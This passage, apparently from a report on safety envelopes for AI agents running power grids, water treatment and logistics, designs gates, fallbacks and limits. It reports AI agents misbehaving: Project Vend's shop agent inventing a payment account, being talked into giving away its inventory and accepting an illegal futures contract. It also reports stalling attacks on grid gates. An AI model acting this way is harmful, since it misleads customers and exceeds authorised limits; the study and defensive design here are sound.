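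Zhou and colleagues tested the gates with a real language model, Qwen3-14B, on a small simulated grid. In 21 runs that needed several actions, the grid recovered 21 times with SiLR, 9 times with the best gate that used the total, and never with the gate that required a safe result. They then ran a larger set of 24 scenarios five times each:

| The gate allows an action if | Recoveries in 120 runs |
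|---|---|
| It clears every violation | 0 |
| The total overload grows by no more than 5 percent | 96 |
| It creates no new violation | 113 |
| It creates no new violation and worsens none by more than 5 percent (SiLR) | 120 |

The gate that used the total often failed because it accepted the first action that improved the total, then got stuck where no further action improved it. SiLR rejected some of those actions, so the model kept searching. In harder tests with both voltage and line violations, gates based on a single score reached recovery only through unsafe steps. The worst of these raised the load on a line from 212 to 282 percent of its rating.

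SiLR's 5 percent allowance applies at every step, so the increases can compound. Over eight steps, a 20 MW overload could grow to 20 × 1.05⁸ = 29.5 MW without breaking the rule. A control room should therefore also compare each overload with its size at the start of the incident.

The rule has no deadline either. Zhou and colleagues ran 60 attacks, none of which made the grid materially worse or led to a false report of recovery. But in some attacks they told the model to stall by making tiny changes, which SiLR permits, and they didn't count an attack as successful if the grid simply never recovered. An overloaded line keeps heating while the model stalls, so the gate needs a timer that hands the problem to a fallback.

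A conventional planning method could solve all 24 scenarios, but it left at least one violation in place in 252 others from the same pool of 600. An operator might deliberately overload a minor line for a few minutes to save a major one. SiLR would block this, which is reasonable for a language model, but the operator must still be able to do it.

### Grid-Agent and a much faster controller

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan repairs to a grid that is outside its limits. The model can reconnect lines in a different pattern, use batteries, or cut load as a last resort. Software tries the plan on a copy of the network. If the plan doesn't help or makes things worse, the software undoes it and the model plans again.

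Shamseldein's controller does the work of automatic generation control (AGC). It uses a decision transformer, a neural network designed like a language model but trained on records of control actions instead of text. It performs only this task, so it isn't a general-purpose model. Every tenth of a second, it proposes setpoints for 48 generators. One check estimates the power flow on every line, and another predicts the frequency over the next second.

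| | Grid-Agent | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest test network | 69 junctions | 140 junctions |
| Time needed | Under 6 to over 16 seconds to solve an incident, depending on the model | About 0.01 seconds per decision |
| After a rejection | The model makes a new plan | Ordinary AGC supplies the command |
| Main result | Four models solved every scenario; two smaller ones solved 63 and 44 percent | The checks replaced 0.78 percent of proposals |

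The two success figures aren't comparable, because the second only measures how often the checks intervened. The more important difference is what happens after a rejection. When a small model failed in Grid-Agent, the grid stayed outside its limits, whereas the faster controller can always use AGC's command instead.

Grid-Agent's 100 percent result also depends on the actions available to the model. One of the actions it used most was adding a battery at a junction it chose, which a dispatcher can't do in 16 seconds unless the battery is already there. Grid-Agent's check tests for new violations but doesn't separately limit how much an existing one may grow. A gate that Zhou and colleagues built on the same principle admitted 11 of 120 attacks designed to concentrate an overload on one line. The gate that used the total admitted 43, and SiLR admitted none.

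The 0.78 percent figure applies only to one trained version of the controller in conditions close to the main test, so an envelope should specify both the version and the conditions. Shamseldein trained the controller for a grid with reduced inertia. On the original grid, which is easier to keep stable, the checks rejected 99.9 percent of its proposals, so AGC was in control nearly all the time. Rejections also rose sharply when demand was 10 to 20 percent below normal. In another test, the checks rejected 95 to 100 percent of the proposals from a separately trained copy of the controller.

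Shamseldein also reports that the controller cut the accumulated control error by over 99 percent compared with AGC, but acknowledges that this figure can mislead. AGC had already reduced the error almost to zero, and the simulator balanced supply and demand at every step, which kept the frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller was used. The experiment's best evidence is for the fallback, which maintained the frequency even when the checks rejected nearly everything.

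The evidence about N-1 is weaker. When Shamseldein simulated the loss of 20 major lines one at a time, the power-flow program failed to find a solution in 19 cases. The paper attributes this to the test network and the solver. Whatever the cause, a gate can't approve a command based on a calculation that found no solution. TwinGridShield's rule of treating unsolvable cases as unsafe is right, provided a fallback is ready.

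### Three stages in the control room

A team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology published a deployment plan in *Communications Engineering* in 2026. According to the journalist 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, it has three stages:

1. Specialized agents help dispatchers with demanding tasks such as forecasting, analyzing incidents and handling emergencies.
2. Agents spread to the desks for load, generation, security and markets, and work together across them.
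3. A hierarchy of agents carries out dispatch from end to end under human supervision.

The team doesn't intend a general-purpose model to replace the dispatcher. The model's outputs must stay within a set of safe actions, subject to power-flow limits, N-1 checks and equipment limits, and people must be able to take over. The team plans to start with low-risk uses and give the agents more control as they prove trustworthy.

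Emergency handling is an odd choice for the first stage, even if the agent only gives advice. Dispatchers have the least time to check advice in an emergency, and emergencies are rare, so the agent builds a track record slowly. Reviewing the next day's maintenance requests, as CAISO's agents do, is a better first stage. It produces hundreds of cases a day, and a reviewer can correct a mistake before anyone disconnects the equipment.

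The second stage brings the risk of shared errors. If the load agent underestimates tomorrow's demand, the generation and security agents that use its forecast will repeat the mistake, so each desk should keep its own measurements and conventional tools.

For the third stage, much like the security agencies, *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering* recommends that people approve the agent's intermediate steps until pilots or field tests justify looser supervision. A control room should judge each type of action separately, because five hundred good decisions about generator output are little evidence that the agent should be allowed to open lines.

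### The five limits

The envelope below is for a model that works alongside the conventional dispatch program. The model has no access to automatic generation control (AGC), load shedding, or the protective relays that disconnect overloaded equipment. All the numbers are illustrative.

The most important time limit is how long a line can stay overloaded. Suppose a line can stay above its normal rating for 15 minutes. To relieve it, a generator must cut its output by 60 MW, which takes 6 minutes at 10 MW a minute. The reduction has to start by minute 9, so the conventional program starts it automatically at minute 8. If the operator needs 3 minutes to check a proposal, the model has 5 minutes to find a better plan. It could try about 18 plans in that time, at 16 seconds each.

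| Limit on | Illustrative limit | Fallback | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A tested model version, with demand and inertia inside the tested ranges; no storm warning or blackout recovery | The model only advises, and the conventional program sets every generator | 5 minutes, until the next dispatch run |
| Plant states | Every line at or below 95 percent of a recently checked rating, now and after the loss of any one element; during a violation, no new overload and none larger than at the start | The conventional program begins to relieve the overload | 8 minutes from the start of the overload |
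| Actions | Changes of up to 60 MW per generator in each dispatch run, and the opening of listed lines | The gate blocks the command, and the conventional program's setpoint applies | 1 second for the gate to check the command |
| Authority | The model may change a generator by up to 20 MW alone; an operator approves larger changes and every line opening | The request expires, the line stays in service, and the conventional program sets the generator | 3 minutes for the operator to decide |
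| Evidence | Measurements under 10 seconds old, switch positions that match the measured flows, and ratings from a register the model can't edit | Generators keep to their last schedule while AGC corrects the frequency | 5 minutes, after which operators dispatch by hand |

The gate and the conventional program may read line ratings from the same register. If so, an entry of 100 MW for a line that can carry only 80 MW will give both the wrong limit, and the fallback may repeat the mistake it was supposed to correct. The relays measure the actual current, so with correct settings they can still disconnect the line before the overload damages it. The other lines then have to carry its power, which they can do only if the N-1 check used the right ratings for them.

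## An envelope for water treatment

At a waterworks, a change in the chlorine dose may take an hour to reach an instrument, whereas an overloaded power line shows up on the dispatcher's screen within seconds. People drinking the water also can't tell whether the dose killed the parasites in it. An envelope for water treatment therefore has to limit what a model does before anyone can see the effects of its earlier actions.

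### From the river to the tap

eCFR defines conventional treatment as coagulation, flocculation, sedimentation and filtration. A chemical makes fine particles stick together, slow stirring gathers them into clumps, the clumps sink in a basin, and filters catch most of the rest. The plant then adds chlorine and holds the water in a contact tank while the chlorine works. It may also add sodium hydroxide to make the water less acidic. Operators clean each filter by backwashing, which means pumping water through it in reverse.

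A general-purpose model could help with most of this work:

| Job | What the model might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coagulant dosing | Suggest a dose from river readings, lab notes and the forecast | Particles pass through the filters |
| Pumping | Plan pump runs around demand and electricity prices | Water spends too little time in the contact tank |
| Filter washing | Choose when to wash each filter | The remaining filters have to take too much flow |
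| Disinfection | Move the chlorine setpoint | Too little leaves parasites alive, and too much forms harmful by-products |
| Alarms | Explain the alarm and find the procedure | The operator acts on a wrong explanation |

For example, if four filters share 400 cubic meters (m³) an hour, washing one raises the flow through each of the others from 100 to 133 m³ an hour. Washing two at once raises it to 200.

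### Limits in the drinking-water rules

US rules give much of the envelope ready-made. These limits apply to plants that filter river or lake water:

| Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|
| Chlorine in water leaving the plant | Never below 0.2 mg/L for more than 4 hours |
| Chlorine, maximum level | 4.0 mg/L |
| Turbidity (cloudiness) after filtration | At most 0.3 units in 95 percent of each month's readings, and never above 1 |
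| *Giardia*, a parasite that chlorine kills slowly | 99.9 percent removed or inactivated |
| Two groups of chlorine by-products | Annual averages of 0.080 and 0.060 mg/L |

eCFR's *Disinfection* gives the minimum chlorine level and the parasite target. eCFR's *Enhanced Filtration and Disinfection* gives the turbidity limits, which apply to systems that serve at least 10,000 people. FindLaw reproduces the chlorine maximum, and eCFR gives the by-product limits.

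A gate shouldn't copy these numbers, because some of them include allowances. A plant that takes 180 turbidity readings in a month is allowed nine above 0.3. A model told to save money within the law could use up all nine by postponing filter washes, leaving none for a real breakdown. The envelope should set tighter limits and reserve the allowances for people.

The by-product limits apply to a running annual average, so no single dose can break them. If three quarters came in at 0.070, 0.075 and 0.080 mg/L, the fourth could be as high as 0.095 without the average exceeding the limit of 0.080. But a model that added a little extra chlorine every day to be safe could break the limit by the end of the year.

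Under the rule in EPA (2014), a plant may raise chlorine above the maximum for as long as necessary to protect public health from specific contamination problems. That decision takes judgment, so a named person should make it. Some larger plants must also consult the state before they change the disinfectant, the point where they add it or the disinfection process, so they can't delegate those changes to a model.

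### Concentration multiplied by time

Chlorine needs time to work. Regulators therefore use CT, which is the chlorine concentration C left in the water multiplied by the contact time T. eCFR's *Analytical and monitoring requirements* lists the CT that inactivates 99.9 percent of *Giardia* at each temperature, acidity and chlorine level. Engineers count this reduction as 3 logs, one for each factor of ten, so

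logs = 3 × CT / (CT for 99.9 percent)

In a plant that filters its water, the filters and the chlorine share the 3 logs. Suppose the state credits one plant's filters with 2 logs, so that its chlorine has to supply 1. In this invented plant:

- Water flows at 400 m³ an hour and spends 50 minutes in the contact tank.
- The dose is 2.0 mg/L, which is 2.0 grams per cubic meter, so the plant uses 400 × 2.0 = 800 grams of chlorine an hour.
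- Organic matter in the water uses up 1.0 mg/L, which leaves 1.0 mg/L at the outlet.
- The water is at 10°C and pH 7.5, where 99.9 percent inactivation takes a CT of 134.

The CT is 1.0 × 50 = 50 mg·min/L, and 3 × 50 / 134 = 1.12 logs, so the plant passes.

When the river cools to 5°C, chlorine works more slowly and the required CT rises to 179. The same dose now gives 3 × 50 / 179 = 0.84 logs, and the plant fails. The chlorine reading is still 1.0 mg/L, five times the legal minimum, so checking that reading alone would not reveal the problem. Raising the level at the outlet to 1.4 mg/L restores 1.12 logs and requires a dose of 2.4 mg/L, or 960 grams an hour.

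Commands that don't involve chlorine can cause the same failure. At 10°C, if the model increases pumping to 500 m³ an hour, the contact time drops to 40 minutes and the result drops to 0.90 logs. If it adds enough sodium hydroxide upstream of the tank to raise the pH to 8, the result is 0.93 logs. The gate should therefore calculate the logs for every command that affects chlorine, flow or pH. This takes one table lookup and one line of arithmetic, without a language model.

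### An hour between the dose and the reading

The most important analyzer is at the outlet of the contact tank. If the water takes 50 minutes to get there, and the sample line and analyzer take another 10, the effect of a dose appears in the model's input data after an hour.

Suppose the model starts raising the chlorine level from the present 1.0 mg/L. It increases the dose by 0.3 mg/L, detects no change five minutes later, and increases it again. By the time the first increase shows at the outlet, it has made 12 small increases totaling 3.6 mg/L. The outlet will reach 4.6 mg/L, which is above the legal maximum.

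The permitted rate of change has to allow for all the changes that are still on their way to the analyzer:

maximum rate = room below the upper limit / delay

The highest setpoint is 1.4 mg/L and the site limit is 2.0 mg/L, which leaves a margin of 0.6 mg/L. Spread over 60 minutes, that margin allows a change of 0.01 mg/L per minute, or 0.05 mg/L per five-minute decision. The gate could instead allow one change of up to 0.6 mg/L and then make the model wait an hour.

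A second analyzer six minutes after the dosing point would allow changes ten times as fast. It couldn't replace the outlet analyzer, because it can't measure how much chlorine the water will use up on the way there. If the outlet analyzer fails, a plant may rely on hand samples every four hours for up to five working days under the rules. The delay could then reach five hours, so the permitted rate falls to a fifth of its normal value. At that point it is simpler to limit the model to giving advice.

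This limit also slows useful changes. A storm might wash enough organic matter into the river to use up another 0.9 mg/L of chlorine within the hour, and a model limited to 0.6 mg/L an hour would need an hour and a half to make up for it. The conventional controller should handle such corrections, while the model only adjusts the target.

### Studies of models in water systems

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a language model running a treatment plant. The study used recorded data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), an experimental plant for security research, and added simulated attacks that made a tank appear to fill. When a forecasting model, TimesFM, predicted a level above 1,000 mm, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite proposed three ways to drain the tank. The software then calculated the effect of each on the forecast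 and chose the best.

The forecast exceeded 1,000 mm in 8 of 15 trials, and the chosen action brought it back below that level in 5 of them. When two smaller forecasting networks replaced TimesFM, the action succeeded in 4 trials with one network and 2 with the other. But each version's success was measured by its own forecast. The network with 4 successes had predicted only 4 breaches, so the comparison doesn't show which version would keep a real tank safer.

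The success threshold was also lenient. The plant manual that the team gave the language model sets the high alarm at 800 mm, but the predicted peak was still above 900 mm in every trial that counted as a success and in the seven trials where the system took no action. The calculation subtracted the drained water linearly and ignored effects such as changes in inflow. The team used it both to choose the actions and to score them.

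The most useful finding for an envelope is that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to a tank that was about to overflow. The software filtered out all of these proposals, and a conventional range limit that accepts only draining commands would also have blocked them.

In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) used small neural networks instead of a language model to control chlorination. The networks ran five chlorine stations in EPANET, a standard simulator of water pipes. They received readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters every five minutes for three simulated days, and had to handle random contamination. They did better than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

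Monsia and colleagues treated breaches of the chlorine limits as one of four quantities to minimize, along with cost, unevenness across the network and sudden changes in dosing. That is reasonable for comparing controllers, but a controller trained this way may allow a few breaches to cut costs. It would need a gate with fixed limits before it could run a real network. Monsia and colleagues used a simulator because people depend on real networks, which rules out experimenting on them.

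Other projects are further from controlling the dosing pump. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn engineers' questions into EPANET simulations. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026) applies language-model agents to urban drainage. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) did use a real drinking-water plant, but only to make predictions.

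None of these studies let a language model act on a live treatment plant, though some plants may already use other kinds of learned controllers. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* announces a commercial product that learns continuously and adjusts plants alongside their existing controls, but the announcement is not evidence of how often the product breaks a limit.

### Oldsmar

On February 5, 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw a remote user open the sodium hydroxide controls and raise the level. The operator immediately reversed the change. The access lasted about three to five minutes, according to *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021). Good Morning America reported that the setpoint had gone from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million and that the water would have taken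 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply. City officials said pH alarms would have caught the change before then (KPBS, 2021).

The sheriff described an attack by an outsider. Two years later, the FBI said it had not been able to confirm this, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* The former city manager, Al Braithwaite, said that the employee who corrected the setpoint had probably changed it by mistake. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had suggested early on that someone meant to enter 110 or 111 and did not delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of a leftover 00 gives 11,100. The sheriff's office told WTSP in 2023 that its investigation was still open.

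An envelope shouldn't depend on who was right. A model could make the same change after misreading a unit or a decimal point, so the useful limits are those that work for all three causes:

| Protection | Intruder | Employee's slip | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the model's tool calls | No effect | No effect | Blocks it |
| Stronger remote login | May block it | No effect | No effect |
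| pH alarm | Helps if an operator responds | Same | Same |
| Permitted range in the dosing controller | Blocks it, unless the intruder can edit the range | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Small dosing pump | Limits the dose | Limits the dose | Limits the dose |

A permitted range of 50 to 150 ppm in the dosing controller would have stopped the change, whatever its cause. The range has to be set in that controller because every command passes through it, whether from a screen, a remote session or a model. Only an engineer with physical access should be able to edit the range. The controller should reject any value outside it and keep the old setpoint. If the controller instead moved the value to the nearest permitted one, an entry of 11,100 ppm would become 150 ppm, which is 50% more than the plant needs.

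The pump's capacity adds a limit that no software can change. In the hypothetical plant, with a flow of 400 m³ an hour, a dose of 100 ppm takes 40 kg of sodium hydroxide an hour, and 11,100 ppm would take 4,440 kg. A pump that can deliver at most 60 kg an hour can't exceed 150 ppm at that flow. At half the flow it could reach 300 ppm, so the plant also needs the limit in the controller.

An authority limit would have been less reliable. Supervisors at Oldsmar regularly logged in remotely, so the operator had ignored an earlier remote session that morning. The plant would have needed a second person to approve large chemical changes, and that person might have missed the zeros too.

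### Hold, hand over or shut down

When a gate blocks the model or the model stops responding, the simplest fallback is to hold the last setting. But source water keeps changing, and "hold" can mean several things. The invented plant needs 1.0 log of inactivation, and its chlorine initially supplies 1.12. The table shows how many logs the chlorine would supply after each change.

| What the fallback holds | Flow rises to 500 m³ an hour | The water uses up another 0.9 mg/L of chlorine | Water cools to 5°C |
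|---|---|---|---|
| Pump output, 800 grams an hour | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Dose, 2.0 mg/L | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Chlorine at the outlet, 1.0 mg/L | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.84 |
| At least 1.0 log, by adjusting the chlorine | 1.0 or more | 1.0 or more | 1.0 or more |

Holding a setting is safe only for a limited time. If the river cools by 0.1°C an hour, the plant falls below 1.0 log after 18 hours, at about 8.2°C. A storm that uses up the chlorine leaves far less time. The conventional controller should therefore hold the result constant by recalculating its target from the measured flow, temperature and pH. It would raise the chlorine to about 1.15 mg/L for the higher flow and 1.25 mg/L for the colder water. Even this controller has to wait for the outlet analyzer after a sudden rise in chlorine use, so the figures in its row describe the plant after the correction has taken effect.

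Manual control can deal with situations that nobody programmed for, if a person is available. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) include a policy for unattended surface-water plants. It requires a certified operator on standby within a reasonable response time, a daily visit, and manual controls for all equipment. If the operator takes 45 minutes to arrive and correct the dose, and the correction takes an hour to show, the plant runs for an hour and 45 minutes without a confirmed dose and treats 700 m³ of water in that time. Operators also make mistakes, as one may have done at Oldsmar.

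Shutdown stops bad water from leaving the plant. The Great Lakes policy requires automatic shutdown for every major alarm and forbids automatic restart. It also requires enough treated water in storage to meet demand during the stoppage. With 2,400 m³ in storage and demand of 400 m³ an hour, the town has six hours. After that the pipes lose pressure, dirty water can leak in, and firefighters may have no supply. US rules allow plants that don't filter their water to shut off automatically when chlorine falls below 0.2 mg/L, unless the state decides that this would endanger health or interfere with firefighting.

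The conventional controller should take over first, with an operator on the way. The plant should shut down only if it can't make the water safe, and a shutdown gives the operator a few hours to find the cause.

### The five limits

In this envelope, the model works above the conventional controllers. It has no access to sodium hydroxide dosing, alarm settings, shutdown or restart. The numbers are illustrative values for the invented plant.

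| Limit on | Illustrative limit | Fallback | Existing controls already cover | New because the model reads text and plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Normal production, water at 5 to 20°C, no storm or contamination warning, tested model version | The model only advises | Plant mode and temperature | Model version and unclear work orders |
| Plant states | At least 1.1 logs from chlorine, 0.8 to 2.0 mg/L at the outlet, turbidity at most 0.2 units | The conventional controller restores the logs; a major alarm shuts the plant down | Chlorine and turbidity ranges, shutdown | The effect of a whole plan on contact time |
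| Actions | Chlorine setpoint of 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L, moved by at most 0.05 every five minutes; one filter out of service at a time | The dosing controller rejects the command and keeps at least 1.0 log | Ranges, rates and interlocks | Harmless steps that add up across separate tasks |
| Authority | The model moves the chlorine setpoint alone; an operator approves pump plans and filter washes | The request expires and the existing schedule continues | Logins and manual restart | Requests that the model makes to staff |
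| Evidence | Analyzer working, within 0.1 mg/L of the last hand sample, and calibrated in the past five days | The model only advises, and staff take samples every four hours | Sensor faults and calibration alarms | Numbers from notes, emails or the model's own reports |

The Great Lakes policy also requires a trial of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty throughout, before a plant may run unattended. A site could reasonably require the same trial for a model. The site would then have to keep one version of the model for much longer than suppliers usually like, because a new version would restart the six months.

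Most of the numerical limits in the table are ordinary process control, and a plant should have them whether or not it uses a model. The limits on text take more work. Suppose a tanker delivers chlorine solution at 10 percent strength, but the delivery note lists 12 percent and the model enters 12 in the dosing controller. The pump then delivers a sixth less chlorine than the screen shows. The outlet level falls from 1.0 to 0.67 mg/L, which gives about 0.76 logs at 10°C. The setpoint hasn't changed, so the range and rate checks don't block anything. The outlet analyzer reveals the error an hour later, after the plant has underdosed 400 m³ of water. Testing a sample from the tanker before anyone enters the strength would prevent this.

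## An envelope for logistics

A logistics company could give a general-purpose model two different jobs. One is to direct the machines that carry goods around a warehouse or yard, where the main danger is a collision. The other is to order goods, plan routes and schedule deliveries. A bad purchase order can leave a clinic without medicine, fill a store with goods nobody needs, or commit the company to a ruinous contract.

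Physics sets most of the limits for the first job and very few for the second, so each job needs its own envelope.

### Speed, separation and zones

The freight-yard vehicle in the Simplex example only had to stop short of a fixed obstacle. People move, so a warehouse vehicle also has to allow for how far someone might walk toward it while it reacts and brakes. The separation it needs is

S = w(t + v/a) + vt + v²/(2a) + c

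Here v is the vehicle's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking, w the person's walking speed, and c an allowance for sensor error. Suppose the vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², the person walks at 1.6 m/s, and the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m:

| Vehicle speed | Person walks | Vehicle travels | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 2.0 m | 4.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.75 m | 2.6 m |
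| 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.3 m | 1.7 m |

Engineers can use the building's layout to set a speed limit for each zone. In an aisle where the vehicle's scanner has a clear view for 5 m, it may travel at 2 m/s. In a packing area where people step out from behind shelves 3 m away, the limit is 1 m/s, and at a blind corner with a 2 m view it is 0.5 m/s. These limits hold only up to a stated load weight, because a heavy load that halves the vehicle's deceleration raises the separation needed at 2 m/s from 4.6 to 7.2 m.

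The vehicle's own safety controller should enforce the limits with its scanner. The model may choose which vehicle fetches which pallet, but it doesn't need access to the speeds or the zone map. If it sends a vehicle down a crowded aisle, the vehicle will keep stopping for people, which wastes time but injures nobody. Stopped vehicles can still block a fire exit, so the site should also limit how many may wait in each zone.

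### Who checks a drafted ODD

Engineers need a description of the building before they can set those limits. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *How to ensure safe operating conditions around robots?*, vehicle developers can use ISO's list of attributes to describe operating conditions, but industry has no standard description. The German research institute has built ODD Agent, which uses foundation models to write a first draft of the description.

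The system takes camera images from several angles, a user's description of the job, and the relevant safety documents. Some of its agents identify the layout, floor surface, lighting, blind spots, people and vehicles in the images. Others search the documents for details such as response times and sensing zones. An orchestrator merges the results into a fixed template, records the source of each entry, and flags fields that are missing or uncertain. The user can then correct the draft in plain language.

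Fraunhofer IKS intends for safety experts to check the draft field by field, but gives no figures for how often the drafts are right. The source labels should make checking faster, but a plausible wrong entry is much harder to notice than a blank field. A hazard that the template has no field for won't appear in the draft at all.

The user can also introduce mistakes. In the institute's example, a user fills an empty field by writing that there is no sunlight because the operating area is indoors. That is probably true in most of the building, but low evening sun can shine through an open loading door and dazzle a camera.

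No single reviewer is likely to catch everything. A shift supervisor knows where people actually walk, including the shortcut they take at the end of the night shift. An engineer should measure the reaction time and braking distance instead of accepting the numbers in a manual. The person responsible for site safety should then sign the ODD before anyone loads it into the vehicles.

### Limits without a law of physics

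A grid operator's gate can calculate where power will flow after a command, but no comparable equation shows whether an order for 500 boxes of a medicine is too large. That depends on how many people fall ill, whether another supplier fails, and how the price changes next month. An order can stay within the physical limits of storage space, truck weight and shelf life and still turn out very badly.

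The company therefore has to choose the remaining limits itself:

- A budget, which counts money the company has committed as well as money it has paid.
- A quantity for each item, which counts goods on the way as well as goods on the shelf.
- A list of approved counterparties, with bank details that the model can't edit.
- A limit on reversibility. The model might place orders that the company can cancel until 5 p.m., but not sign a one-year contract.
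- Service obligations, such as a delivery to a clinic by noon every Thursday.

Service obligations, like the waterworks' duty to restore supply, need a fallback that takes action, because a gate can't meet them by refusing commands. The clinic is a three-hour drive away, so a van has to leave by 9 a.m. under the ordinary schedule, whether or not the model has planned a route.

### Why a permitted order does harm later

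Suppose a depot uses 20 pallets of a medicine a week, wants 100 in stock, and waits three weeks for deliveries. Stock is down to 40, so the model orders 60. A week later nothing has arrived and stock is at 20, so it orders 80. The week after that, stock is at zero and it orders 100. Each order equals the gap between current stock and the target, and none exceeds a cap of 100 pallets per order, but together they bring in 240 pallets, or twelve weeks' supply. If the medicine keeps for eight weeks, the depot will have to throw some of it away.

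People make this mistake too. In the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s, four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Spare stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and shipments typically take two weeks. A small rise in that demand tends to produce much larger swings in orders further up the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect.

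In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models. They ran the 25-week game 30 times for each setup. In every run, customers ordered 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

| Model in all four roles | Average cost | Cost of the worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
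|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Even without the cap or the training, Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, ran the supply chain at 77 percent lower cost than teams of university students. The worst runs are more of a concern, since a company experiences only one run. When the researchers held customer demand constant at 4 units, the models' orders still varied from run to run, and the variation increased up the chain and over the weeks. Taking a majority vote of 10 or 100 answers for each order didn't help. Long and colleagues blame systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods already on the way, which a vote reproduces.

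Training the model worked when the reward was based on costs from all four roles. When each role had a separate model trained only on that role's costs, the chain did worse than with no training. A company with several depots may run a similar risk if it gives each depot's agent its own savings target.

The spending cap limited purchases to twice total customer demand and cut the cost of the worst run by 45 percent. Its effect on average cost is less certain, because the paper reports a saving of 22 percent for Qwen-3 4B in one place and 3 percent in another. The researchers could base the cap on total demand because they had set the demand themselves, but a real company has only a forecast.

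### What newer models still get wrong

None of those models is among the strongest of late 2026. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, as purchasing managers for an electronics importer. Over 26 simulated weeks, the models had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, and write down their reasoning with every order.

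Each of the four models detected 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week. The two that detected problems slightly faster than the others still had higher costs than a simple ordering rule that used none of the warning signs. In scenarios with long port delays, 34 to 43 percent of the bad weeks that a model had correctly diagnosed still ended with empty shelves, partly because of how severe those weeks were.

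Some errors were ordering too little, and others were spending too much to prevent shortages. Stopping orders until a congested port clears prolongs the shortage, because orders placed during the congestion arrive as it ends. Sea freight cost $4 a unit, air freight $15, and a missed sale $20. Leaving storage costs aside, paying the extra $11 for air freight is worthwhile only if there is at least a 55 percent chance that the sale would otherwise be missed.

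An envelope for medicine can't use that calculation, because no price per unit makes up for a missed insulin delivery. It needs a minimum stock that the model may not go below to save money. A gate also shouldn't approve an order just because the model's explanation is correct, since the explanations here were often better than the orders.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested more recent models in a larger simulation. In each run, one model managed 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders took three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. A conventional program that set stock targets from recent sales finished with 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three of its runs and averaged 309,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their twelve runs beat the program.

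So the best model is now better than a good conventional rule at this job, at least in one simulated world with three runs per model. The failures still help in setting limits. In one run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in five weeks. It ordered another 80 units of one product in the bundle when the warehouse already held 2,158 and none had sold in those weeks. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake, then repeated it five days later.

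An order for 80 units would pass almost any cap on a single order. A limit on total stock would have stopped it.

### Project Vend and its successors

In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent searched for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work. It lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The only limit on its order sizes was an instruction not to make orders "excessively larger" than the space available (Willison, *Project Vend*).

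Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. The agent could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before it ordered. It had to research prices and delivery times before it quoted them, and it still needed a person to make purchases. Anthropic counts the required procedures among the most effective changes.

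A second agent, installed as the shop's chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. The executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

Both agents were also ready to sign an illegal contract. An employee proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January at 65 cents a pound and settling any difference from the market price in cash. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The contract's value of $260 would fall under most spending caps, but the shop could have lost more than that. If onions had risen to $2 a pound, it would have owed 400 × $1.35 = $540, and the price had no upper limit. A gate should therefore restrict the type of contract as well as its value.

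Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

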